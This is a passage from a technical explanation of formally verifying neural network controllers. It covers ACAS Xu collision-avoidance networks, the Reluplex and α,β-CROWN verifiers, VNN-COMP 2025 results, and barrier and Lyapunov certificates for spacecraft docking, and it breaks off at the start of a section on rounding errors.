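The network returns five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It has a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

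Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published ten properties that these networks should have. The third says that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As linear inequalities, the situation is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

The negated property asks for an input in this region at which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If y₀ is its score and y₁ to y₄ are the others, this means

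y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄.

Neither list contains an "or", so all the branching in the formula comes from the network that connects them.

### Two cases per unit

Each of these networks has 300 *ReLU* units, arranged in six layers of 50. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs r, the larger of z and zero. In the formula, it becomes one linear equation for z and one "or":

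(z ≤ 0 and r = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and r = z).

Both cases include z = 0, but they give the same r there, so the overlap is harmless.

Once we fix each unit to one of its two cases, the whole network is a single linear function, and simplex can check the remaining linear constraints. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so checking a single decision by a 300-unit network could involve about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

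Most of these combinations are impossible because the network has only five inputs. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space with a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. The 50 units have about 10¹⁵ combinations of cases, so fewer than one in 400 million can occur. Later layers divide these pieces further, but the small number of inputs is probably an important reason exact methods can handle the ACAS Xu networks.

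### Reluplex: repair first, split later

A standard SMT solver treats each unit's "or" like any other logical "or" and may have to choose a case for hundreds of units. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, postpones these choices. It extends simplex to treat z and r as a linked pair that can temporarily violate the ReLU rule.

A network with two units, constructed for illustration, shows the procedure. Its input x is between −2 and 3, and

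z₁ = x, z₂ = x − 1, y = r₁ − r₂.

The output y is 0 when x is negative, equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and is 1 when x is greater than 1. Suppose an engineer claims that y is always below 0.9. To check this, the solver looks for an x that gives y ≥ 0.9.

1. Reluplex begins with x = 0, so z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −1. Both outputs and y are 0.
2. Since y is too low, simplex raises r₁ to 0.9. All the linear constraints now hold, but the first pair violates the ReLU rule, because z₁ is 0 and r₁ is 0.9.
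3. Reluplex repairs the pair by changing one of its members. Lowering r₁ to 0 would make y too low again, so suppose it raises z₁ to 0.9. This moves x to 0.9 and z₂ to −0.1.
4. Both pairs now obey the rule, so the solver returns the counterexample x = 0.9.

The solver did not have to split on either unit. Now suppose it is checking a true claim, that y is always below 1.5. Simplex raises r₁ to 1.5, and the repair moves x to 1.5. The second pair is then wrong, because z₂ = 0.5 requires r₂ = 0.5. Correcting it lowers y to 1, so simplex raises r₁ to 2, and the next repair moves x to 2. Each round raises x by 0.5 without getting closer to a solution.

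To stop such chases, Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits on a pair that has needed too many. Here it splits on the second unit:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, then r₂ = 0 and x ≤ 1. This limits r₁ to 1, so y cannot reach 1.5.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 1, so z₁ is positive and r₁ = x. Since r₂ = x − 1, y is exactly 1.

The two units have four combinations, but two cases are enough because the bounds on x fix the first unit in each case without a split. Reluplex tightens bounds this way throughout the search, and each unit it fixes without a split halves the number of combinations left.

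Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove the head-on property for all 42 networks on which they tested it. General-purpose SMT solvers had timed out on most of a set of simpler questions about the same networks. But Reluplex was slow by present standards. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its successor, Marabou, followed in 2019.

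### Whole-number variables and sloping bounds

*Mixed-integer programming* expresses the two cases of a ReLU unit with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities are enough:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give r = z. With a = 0, the first and third give r = 0. A unit whose z cannot change sign doesn't need the variable a, so computing tight bounds l and u beforehand can reduce the number of variables.

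A mixed-integer solver first lets each variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver fixes one a to 0 and then to 1, and solves the relaxed problem again each time. Like Reluplex, it splits on units, but it uses the relaxed problem to find which splits it can skip.

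*Bound propagation* avoids solving a linear program for every case by computing limits on each layer from the limits on the layer before. Plain intervals are fast to compute but loose. In the two-unit network, r₁ is at most 3 and r₂ is at least 0, so intervals only show that y is at most 3, although its true maximum is 1.

Sloping bounds are tighter because they retain the dependence on x. As z₁ goes from −2 to 3, r₁ stays on or below the straight line from 0 to 3, so r₁ ≤ 0.6x + 1.2. For the second unit, r₂ ≥ α(x − 1) holds for every α from 0 to 1. With α = 0.6, the x terms cancel:

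y ≤ 0.6x + 1.2 − 0.6(x − 1) = 1.8.

This α is the best for the example, but its bound of 1.8 does not prove that y is below 1.5. The program then branches on the sign of z₂ and computes new bounds for each case, which show that y is at most 1 in both.

The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. It improves the slopes by gradient ascent and processes many branches at once on a graphics processor. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools seem to be converging on this combination of linear bounds and branching.

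### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof that the problem is in NP is the same as for formulas of linear inequalities, except that the certificate lists whether each unit is active or inactive instead of whether each atom is true or false.

The other half shows that a fast method for networks would also solve SAT. It translates any Boolean formula into a network that can produce a certain output only if the formula is satisfiable. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that applies this idea to formulas with three literals per clause. The following construction has the same number of units as theirs.

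Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause "p or q or not r", add a ReLU unit that computes

max(0, r − p − q).

If p and q are 0 and r is 1, the clause is false and the unit outputs 1. For every other combination of zeros and ones, the unit outputs 0. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these units' outputs, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

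The inputs could cheat by taking values such as ½. For example, no true-or-false values satisfy all four of the clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q", but p = q = ½ makes all four units output 0. Two more units per variable prevent this by computing

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms, and the property requires it to be at most 0. The original formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

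The proof concerns the worst case. In the 2025 competition, three tools correctly solved all 100 instances of this benchmark, which had up to 100 variables. A fourth, PyRAT, solved only 59.

### A tree and a network on Atari Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no formulas for Atari Pong, so they checked their 769-node tree for *robustness*, a property of single decisions. A controller is ε-robust at a state if it chooses the same action everywhere in a box that extends ε in each direction from that state.

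For a tree, the largest such ε is easy to find. Each leaf is a single polyhedron, so for every leaf with a different action, one linear program finds the closest state that leads there. The smallest of these distances is the largest such ε. The work grows in proportion to the number of leaves, and a tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves.

Bastani and colleagues did this at five random states and ran Reluplex on a neural network at the same states.

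| | Tree with 769 nodes | Neural network, with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Time per state | under 2.9 seconds | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and one timeout after an hour |
| Precision of ε | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Origin of the controller | imitates a network that plays from screen images | trained separately on seven numbers that describe the game |

The tree computed a different function from the network rather than imitating it, so part of the gap in speed could come from the particular network. The difference in precision does not explain the gap, since the tree was faster even though its answers were far more exact. A tree with 7,967 nodes took 36 to 40 seconds per state, which suggests that the time for trees grows only slightly faster than their size.

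The timings are also from 2018, and network verifiers have improved greatly since then. Robustness is a weak property for a controller because the tree could be robust at a state where its action loses the game.

### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between neural network verifiers on machines of equal cost. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six properties checked on one network each. In 2025, each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved every instance, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

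The cersyve benchmark is closer to closed-loop verification. It combines a controller, its system and a proposed safe set into one large network. The tool then has to prove that every state in the set is safe and that the system never leaves the set, as in the thermostat's one-step check.

| Tool | Main method | ACAS Xu, of 186 | cersyve, of 12 | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
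|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds and branching | 186 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | DPLL(T) with bounds as the theory solver | 186 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes and branching | 185 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | zonotopes and branching | 183 | 11 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | sets of reachable outputs | 110 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | sets of reachable outputs | 186 | did not enter | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | sampling | 161 | 6 | 55 | 437 |

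The table lists the tools in order of their overall ranking under the strict rule. The counts of wrong answers cover all 16 regular benchmarks and include cases where a tool reported a failure without giving a valid counterexample.

On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 1.42 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.45, although α,β-CROWN needs about 6 seconds to start. On this benchmark, proofs that could take days in 2017 now take at most two minutes. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the competition machines had up to 64 processor cores or a graphics processor.

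Two other benchmarks concern control:

- LinearizeNN checks whether a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stays close to a piecewise-linear model of it. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 instances. With such a proof, an engineer could put the simpler model and an error term into a formula, as for cart-pole.
- LSNC-ReLU checks the stability of a small drone under a neural network controller. Only α,β-CROWN has a result, solving all 80 instances, and its own team proposed the benchmark. A second network stands in for the drone's equations, so the proofs apply to the real drone only if that network is accurate.

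Most of the wrong answers came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and declares a property true if it finds no violation. Its developers acknowledge that such answers are not proofs. The other wrong answers are more serious because they came from tools that are supposed to prove their results.

The two columns differ in how the organizers checked counterexamples. When they reran a counterexample, the strict rule required it to violate the property exactly, while the tolerant rule allowed a discrepancy of one millionth because rounding differs between machines.

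Even the tolerant count may be too low. The organizers usually do not know the correct answer, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark avoids this problem because its designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 instances. NeuralSAT classified 12 of them as safe and CORA classified 18 as safe, and both tools received points for these answers under the strict rule.

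### The right advice, one second before a collision

A network can satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still guide an aircraft into a collision. The head-on property, for example, covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet within about 0.93 seconds. The strongest advisory, a turn of 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time.

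A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. If these two aircraft are at the same altitude, it is too late for any advisory to prevent one, even though the network's current advisory is correct. The decisions that mattered came earlier, and checking them one by one requires knowing which advisory is right at each distance, which depends on what the network will advise afterwards.

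Bak and Tran examined whole encounters in their 2022 study, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that only flies straight. They also rounded the network's inputs, as Jia and Rinard did.

The backward search starts from the states that count as a collision and computes, for each advisory, the states that would lead to them one step later. It keeps only those in which the network issues that advisory, then repeats the computation from those states. If every backward path ends before reaching a possible start of an encounter, the rounded system is safe.

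Some paths reached a starting state. Bak and Tran then refined the rounding until they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide even without rounding, sensor noise or an intruder that swerves. Assuming noise-free sensors and an intruder that does not swerve would have weakened a proof of safety, but it makes these counterexamples more convincing. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result is not evidence about aircraft in service.

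### How a single decision can prove an endless flight

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove that a controller stays safe for unlimited time by checking its decisions one at a time. Their approach, VerSAILLE, splits the work between a theorem prover and a network verifier.

Their main example is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. VerSAILLE has three steps:

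1. An engineer writes a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the acceptable actions in each state without choosing between them. Full braking is always acceptable, while coasting or accelerating requires a large enough gap. With a theorem prover, the engineer proves that any controller that obeys the envelope avoids a crash forever. This proof includes an inductive invariant, which here consists of the states where braking can still prevent a crash.
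2. A program turns the envelope into a formula that is true for a state and an action if the envelope allows that action.
3. A network verifier searches for a state in the invariant where the network chooses an action that makes this formula false. If none exists, the network obeys the envelope, so the proof from the first step applies to it.

The verifier does not need to unroll the system because the theorem prover has already accounted for the motion of the cars. An engineer who retrains the network only has to repeat the last step.

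Verifiers for ReLU networks accept only linear inequalities, but the formulas are rarely linear. For example, a car that closes the gap at speed v and brakes at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to match the speed of the car ahead. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, this is 40 metres.

Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which adds linear approximations to the formula. For speeds up to 100, for example, a gap of 50²/(2B) is enough if v ≤ 50, and 100²/(2B) is enough if v is higher. This approximation is coarse, since at 20 metres per second it requires a gap of 250 metres instead of 40. More pieces make it tighter but create more cases.

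Mosaic divides the input space into regions where the verification problem is purely linear and gives each region's problem to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic computes the polyhedron around it on which every ReLU unit stays either active or inactive. The network is a single linear function there, so an SMT solver can test the original nonlinear formula without encoding the network's units and rule out spurious counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues prove that the method reports "unsafe" exactly when a real violation exists within the chosen input ranges.

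The two networks tested for the car had 128 and 256 ReLU units, and each analysis took between 53 and 144 seconds. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. Two rounds of retraining, with some runs starting in the unsafe regions, removed all the violations except those at gaps of 0.08 or less, which a separate emergency brake would have to cover.

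For comparison, four tools that follow the closed loop forward in time were run on 0.009% of the problem's states. Only NNV proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for 0.1 seconds. These tools solve a different problem, however, because they do not start from an envelope already proved safe.

### Thousands of unsafe regions

Teuber and colleagues also applied their method to networks for a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. These networks are separate from the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns. The system has one network for each previous advisory, each with 270 ReLU units. The researchers reused the envelope from an earlier proof about this system.

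The analysis covered encounters with an intruder in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet. Of the eight networks, the two used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,426 unsafe regions, and listing them all took three to four and a half hours per network.

In one of the failures, the system has advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. A different advisory could have avoided it.

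An unsafe region contains states where the network's advice falls outside the envelope. Such advice does not always lead to a collision, because an envelope may forbid actions that would have avoided one. The two proofs do not cover states where the network advises "clear of conflict", and they apply only when the intruder neither climbs nor descends. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to change altitude, they found counterexamples again.

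## Spacecraft docking: proofs with no time limit

In the VerSAILLE example, an engineer wrote the rule that keeps the car safe forever. A learning algorithm can also produce the function that such a proof relies on. Two papers from 2024 try to prove that a learned controller always docks a small spacecraft with another one. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) use k-induction, which extends the thermostat's one-step check to several steps. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train a second neural network whose values prove that the controller works.

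### Two spacecraft and a speed limit

The *deputy* spacecraft flies towards the *chief*, which stays at the origin of a plane. The state is (x, y, v_x, v_y), the deputy's position in metres and its velocity in metres per second. The controller chooses two thrust forces, F_x and F_y, each between −1 and 1 newton. The deputy weighs 12 kilograms, so its acceleration is

2n·v_y + 3n²·x + F_x/12 in the x direction,

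−2n·v_x + F_y/12 in the y direction,

where n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief orbits. These are the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation of orbital motion near another spacecraft. Within 25 metres of the chief and at 0.2 metres per second, the terms with n contribute less than 0.0005 metres per second squared, while full thrust contributes 0.083. The deputy therefore moves much like a puck on ice, which keeps going until something pushes it.

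For a fixed time step, the next state is a weighted sum of the four state variables and the two forces. The sines and cosines in the exact solution are constants because they depend only on n times the step length. Unlike the cart-pole model, this model needs no error term for approximating nonlinear equations.

The speed limit is not linear. It allows the deputy to fly faster when it is further away:

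√(v_x² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²).

To bound the length of a vector with linear formulas, Mandal and colleagues measure how far it reaches in each of N evenly spaced directions and take the largest value, m. The length is between m and m / cos(π/N). For the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, eight directions give a largest reach of 4.95, along the diagonal, and an upper bound of 5.36. Mandal and colleagues use 400 directions, so their two bounds differ by only 0.003%.

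A state counts as unsafe if the upper bound on its speed reaches the limit computed from the lower bound on its distance. The unsafe states include every state that exceeds the real speed limit and a few that are just within it, so a proof of safety also holds for the real limit.

Mandal and colleagues replace the original docking region, a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres, with a square of side 0.7 metres. The square's corners are 0.495 metres from the centre, so a deputy that reaches the square has also reached the circle. Their controller is also smaller, with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units instead of two hidden layers of 256 units with a smooth activation function.

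### Induction over several steps

The thermostat's one-step check can fail because of a state that the system never reaches. *K-induction* is less strict and has two parts:

- Base case: from every allowed start, the first k states are safe.
- Step: whenever k consecutive states are safe, the next state is safe too.

The proof has a base case and an induction step. The base case shows that the first k states are safe, using an unrolled formula like the one for cart-pole. The step shows that any k safe states in a row are followed by another safe state. To check the step, the solver ignores the starting region and searches for k safe states in a row followed by an unsafe one. If both parts hold, the system is safe for all time, because the step can be applied again and again to the latest k states.

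Suppose a machine's error must stay between −1 and 1, and each error is half the error two steps earlier. The state is (e, f), where e is the current error and f is the next one. Each step changes the state to (f, e/2). Both errors start between −1 and 1.

With k = 1, the step fails. The solver returns the state (0, 5), where the current error is safe but the next one is 5. The machine never reaches this state, but the formula doesn't exclude it. With k = 2, two consecutive safe states require both e and f to be between −1 and 1. The error after that is e/2, which is at most 0.5 in size, so the step holds.

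A larger k does not always help. Some systems could cycle through safe but unreachable states for any number of steps and then enter an unsafe one, so the induction step has a counterexample for every k. The engineer then has to find an extra inequality that excludes those unreachable states. Each increase in k also adds another copy of the controller to the formula.

### Getting closer or slowing down

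Arrival is a *liveness* property, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite flight refutes it, because the deputy might still dock later. The usual approach is to find a *ranking function*, a quantity that keeps falling by at least some fixed amount and cannot fall forever. The obvious candidate is the distance to the chief, and Mandal and colleagues use the Manhattan distance |x| + |y|, which is piecewise linear.

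However, the distance does not always fall within a few steps, because a deputy that is drifting away has to brake first. Mandal and colleagues report that counterexamples to properties such as "the distance decreases" clustered in a cone-shaped region where the deputy is already close to the chief along one axis and needs elaborate manoeuvres to dock.

The k-induction study therefore weakens the property. After k steps, either the Manhattan distance or the speed |v_x| + |v_y| must have fallen by more than some positive ε. The solver looks for a start where neither has:

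|x_k| + |y_k| ≥ |x₀| + |y₀| − ε

and |v_x,k| + |v_y,k| ≥ |v_x,0| + |v_y,0| − ε.

The check covers positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis and velocity components between −0.2 and 0.2. Mandal and colleagues divided this space into 25 subregions by position, and split a subregion further whenever the solver timed out. In each subregion, they increased k from 1 until the solver found no counterexample, up to a maximum of 20. They used the solver Marabou with ten parallel workers and a limit of 5,000 seconds per query. Marabou passed a mixed-integer encoding to the optimization program Gurobi.

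The property held in all 71 final subregions. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. A 12-step formula contains 480 ReLU units. Half the subregions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The average was 194 seconds, which implies about 3.8 hours in total. Subregions near the chief were the hardest.

The original, larger controller had failed this check in many subregions for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest about 0.7 metres from the chief, flies steadily away and turns around only after many steps. Besides shrinking the network, Mandal and colleagues changed the training to make such flights less likely:

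- The deputy starts within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150.
- The controller no longer receives the speed and the speed limit as separate inputs.
- The reward depends on the Manhattan distance, the same quantity that appears in the property.

From the same start, the new controller flies almost straight to the chief.

### What the weakened property leaves open

If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling by ε until it was below zero, which is impossible. The distance must therefore fall at some point, but the deputy may still never dock. For example, its distance could alternate between 5 and 4 metres while its speed alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second. One of the two falls at every change, so the property always holds.

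The study's abstract presents the result as a liveness proof, but Mandal and colleagues acknowledge in the discussion that it does not prove that the deputy arrives. They say they would still have to prove a second property, that once the deputy starts moving closer, it gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps. As printed, this property would not be enough either, because the alternating flight also satisfies it. The check also doesn't show that the deputy stays within the positions and speeds that the check covers.

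Mandal and colleagues also tried a method resembling predicate abstraction, with grid cells as the abstract states. If no chain of moves between cells formed a loop or left the grid, every starting point would lead to the chief. But loops remained however finely they divided the cells, and every cell had a path out of the grid. As with the faulty thermostat, such paths can be spurious.

### A function that falls until the deputy docks

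A *certificate function* V assigns a number to every state. One classic kind is the steadily falling Lyapunov function, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used to prove stability. The other is the *barrier function*, which has high values in the unsafe region and never rises to that level from an allowed start, which proves safety. Mandal and colleagues combine the two. For some constants α > β and ε > 0, they require:

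- V(s) ≤ β for every allowed start s,
- V(s) − V(s′) ≥ ε for every state s outside the docking region with V(s) ≤ β, where s′ is the next state,
- V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s.

The deputy starts with V at most β, and each step before docking lowers V by at least ε. V therefore stays at or below β, so the deputy cannot enter an unsafe state, where V would be at least α. Because V cannot fall below its lowest possible value, ψ, the deputy must dock within (β − ψ)/ε steps.

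For example, suppose an object on a line halves its distance to the origin at every step. It starts at most 8 metres away, distances of 10 metres or more are unsafe, and the goal is to get within 1 metre. Let V be the distance, with β = 8, α = 10 and ε = 0.5. Outside the goal, the distance is more than 1, so each step lowers it by more than 0.5. All three conditions hold, and they prove that the object reaches the goal within 8/0.5 = 16 steps, although it actually needs at most three.

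For the spacecraft, the bound is much looser. Mandal and colleagues use β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. If the lowest value of V is −10, the value they assign to docked states, the bound is 110 million steps. The papers do not give the length of a step, but a related docking model in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses one second. At that rate, 110 million steps take about three and a half years. In simulations, all the controllers with at least 16 units per layer docked within 60 steps on average. The proof guarantees that the deputy arrives, but not that it arrives before running out of fuel.

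### The conditions as solver queries

V is a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 ReLU units. At first, the network had to learn all three conditions. Mandal and colleagues then added a *filter*, a few lines of code around the network that set V to −10 in the docking region and to 1.2 in the unsafe region. Since α is 1.00001, the third condition now holds automatically, and the solver doesn't have to search for an unsafe state with V(s) < α.

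Two queries remain:

- Start: s is an allowed start, and V(s) > β.
- Step: s is neither docked nor unsafe, V(s) ≤ β, and the next state s′ is either unsafe, or not docked with V(s) − V(s′) < ε.

If both are unsatisfiable, the certificate is valid.

The starting region is the polyhedron |x| ≤ a, |y| ≤ a and v_x = v_y = 0, so the deputy always starts at rest. The solver can treat the area outside the docking square as four polyhedra: x > 0.35, x < −0.35, y > 0.35 and y < −0.35. The unsafe region, also a union of polyhedra, contains the states that break the bounded speed limit and those more than a + 1 metres from the chief along either axis. Because distant positions count as unsafe, a proof of safety also shows that the deputy never leaves the region the proof covers.

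The step query contains one copy of the controller and two copies of V, for a total of 160 ReLU units. Unrolling the controller for 50 steps would take 2,000 units and would not prove anything about later steps. Unrolling is still useful when a proof over a fixed number of steps is enough. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes it faster by applying α,β-CROWN's approach of linear bounds and branching to the network and the system's equations together.

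### Training until the solver finds nothing

The controller and the certificate are trained together, in a loop called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*:

1. Train a controller by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Sample states and adjust both networks until V meets the conditions at every sampled state. The program adds up a penalty for each violation and lowers the total by gradient descent.
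3. Ask Marabou for a state that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training data and return to step 2. If it finds none, stop.

A penalty of zero only shows that the sampled states meet the conditions, so the proof depends entirely on the solver's answer in the last round. To leave room for error between samples, the penalty requires V to fall by 10⁻⁴ per step, a thousand times the decrease the solver checks for. The program adds several states around each counterexample because a network could otherwise learn that one point and stay wrong next to it. VESPA also retrains on counterexamples but changes only the controller, while this loop can also change the function used to prove the controller safe.

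Reinforcement learning alone did not consistently produce safe controllers. Mandal and colleagues simulated 4,000 flights for each of several network sizes. Nearly all the larger networks docked reliably, but safety varied with no clear pattern. Networks with two layers of 16 units were safe in 30% of flights, those with two layers of 32 in 5%, and those with two layers of 64 in 100%.

The filter raised the number of successful runs from one to 12 out of 25. Mandal and colleagues tried starting regions with a = 1 to 5 metres, with five runs for each and a limit of 12 hours per run. Without the filter, the only success was for the smallest region, after eight rounds and three hours. With the filter, all five runs succeeded for 1 metre and for 2 metres, and two of five for 3 metres. None succeeded for 4 or 5 metres.

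### From 3 metres to 11

To cover larger regions, Mandal and colleagues build a chain of certificates. The first controller docks from up to 3 metres away. The second starts from up to 5 metres away, but it only has to bring the deputy to a state where the first certificate is at most β. The first controller then takes over, and its proof applies from there. Each further controller hands over to the one before it in the same way.

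| Starting region, along each axis | Rounds in this stage (mean) | Successful runs | Fastest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3 metres | 2–3 (2.5) | 2 of 5 | 1.0 hours |
| up to 5 metres | 2–9 (4.4) | 5 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| up to 7 metres | 2–3 (2.8) | 5 of 5 | 2.5 hours |
| up to 9 metres | 2–5 (3.4) | 5 of 5 | 3.6 hours |
| up to 11 metres | 1–5 (2.6) | 5 of 5 | 5.7 hours |

The 5.7-hour total counts only the fastest run of each stage, so it excludes three first-stage runs that reached the 12-hour limit. The result is five controllers and a rule for switching between them, verified for a deputy that starts at rest within a 22-metre square. In the original benchmark, the deputy starts 150 metres away.

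*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an overview of a research programme that worked with the Stanford team on docking, describes the proofs as state of the art. It also says the proofs show the limits of current methods, which can handle only a few inputs and actions and relatively simple dynamics.

### Making certificates easier to find and check

The success of the filter suggests that it helps to design a system with its proof in mind. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this in another docking task with a speed limit. Its program searches for a controller and a certificate at the same time, and an exact check decides whether the certificate is valid. Every run found new certified designs when the search kept certified candidates for further improvement, but no run found any without this rule.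 Looking for certificates afterwards worked for only 2 of the 9,399 controllers that the unverified search had produced.

These controllers are much simpler than neural networks. Each force is a weighted sum of the state variables, and the certificate is a quadratic function. Language models proposed many of the candidates but are not used to check them or during flight. *LLM2Cert* (2026) also uses language models to propose certificates and checks them with an SMT solver or a proof assistant.

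Another way to save work is to check fewer states. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains ReLU barrier functions for continuous-time systems. Such a system can leave the safe region only by crossing its boundary, so the verifier checks the barrier's rate of change only on the linear pieces that meet the boundary. It separately confirms that the region contains no unsafe states. The training also penalizes networks with many pieces along the boundary. As in the docking study, counterexamples go back into the training data.

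### Certificates that may rise for a few steps

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, combine barrier functions with k-induction. An ordinary barrier function B must not rise at any step. Theirs may rise for a while, as long as it has come back down after k steps. The conditions are:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every allowed start,
- B(s) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state,
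- one step raises B by at most ε, from any state with B(s) ≤ (k − 1)ε,
- k steps together do not raise B, from any state with B(s) ≤ 0.

B is therefore at most 0 at the start and after k, 2k, 3k steps and so on. In between, it can rise at most k − 1 times, by at most ε each time, so it never reaches the values it takes in unsafe states. This proves that the spacecraft stays safe, but not that it arrives.

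Wooding and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems with two state variables each, again by training a network and retraining it on counterexamples. One certificate, with k = 2, passed after a single retraining, and another, with k = 3, passed on the seventh attempt. None of the three certificates met the stricter conditions of an ordinary barrier function. A different network might have met them, so the systems may still have ordinary barrier functions.

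Their first example also has a gap. The check covers only states whose two coordinates lie between −2 and 2, and the theory assumes that the system never leaves this square. According to the published equations, a run from the allowed start (1.5, −1) leaves the square after about a dozen steps. It then moves away from the unsafe region, but the certificate does not prove this.

### Proofs about a model fitted to data

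A solver needs formulas for the system, and Wooding and colleagues obtain them from a single recorded run. They assume the next state is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x₁, x₂ and sin²(x₁), with unknown weights. If the run is varied enough, they can find the weights by solving a system of linear equations. In one example with six possible terms, a run of length 7 was enough.

In the thermostat example, suppose an engineer knows that the next temperature with the heater on is w·x + c, but does not know w and c. If two readings show 18 degrees leading to 20.2 and 19 leading to 21.1, then w = 0.9 and c = 4. These values give the exact formula, so a proof about the formula applies to the room.

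If the sensor shows 21.0 instead of 21.1, the same calculation gives w = 0.8 and c = 5.8. In this model, a temperature of at most 20 leads to at most 21.8, so a solver would correctly prove that the heater never takes the model above 21.9. But in the real room, a start at 20 degrees leads to 22.

A missing term has a similar effect. If someone opens a window only after the recorded run, no formula fitted to the data can account for the heat that escapes.

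The proofs by Wooding and colleagues therefore apply to the real system only if the measurements contain no noise and the list includes every term in the true equations. Both conditions held in their tests because they generated the data from known formulas. They suggest that earlier work on noisy data could extend the method, but they do not do this themselves. To apply the method to a real machine, an engineer would need a proven bound on how far the fitted model differs from it, and could then add that bound to the formula as an error term, as for cart-pole.

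The equations in the docking proofs come from physics, so the proofs do not depend on fitted data. They do assume that the deputy measures its position and velocity exactly and that its thrusters deliver exactly the force the controller commands. Jain and colleagues relax the measurement assumption for their simpler controllers, proving that their best docking designs still work when measurement errors stay within a stated limit.

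## Rounding errors: when "no counterexample" is wrong

An engineer can test a counterexample by replaying it, but has to trust an answer of "unsatisfiable" unless the solver also supplies a proof. The false proofs at VNN-COMP show that this trust can be misplaced. Such errors can come from programming mistakes or from rounding.

Computers usually store real numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order in which its terms are added.

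### Two programs that round

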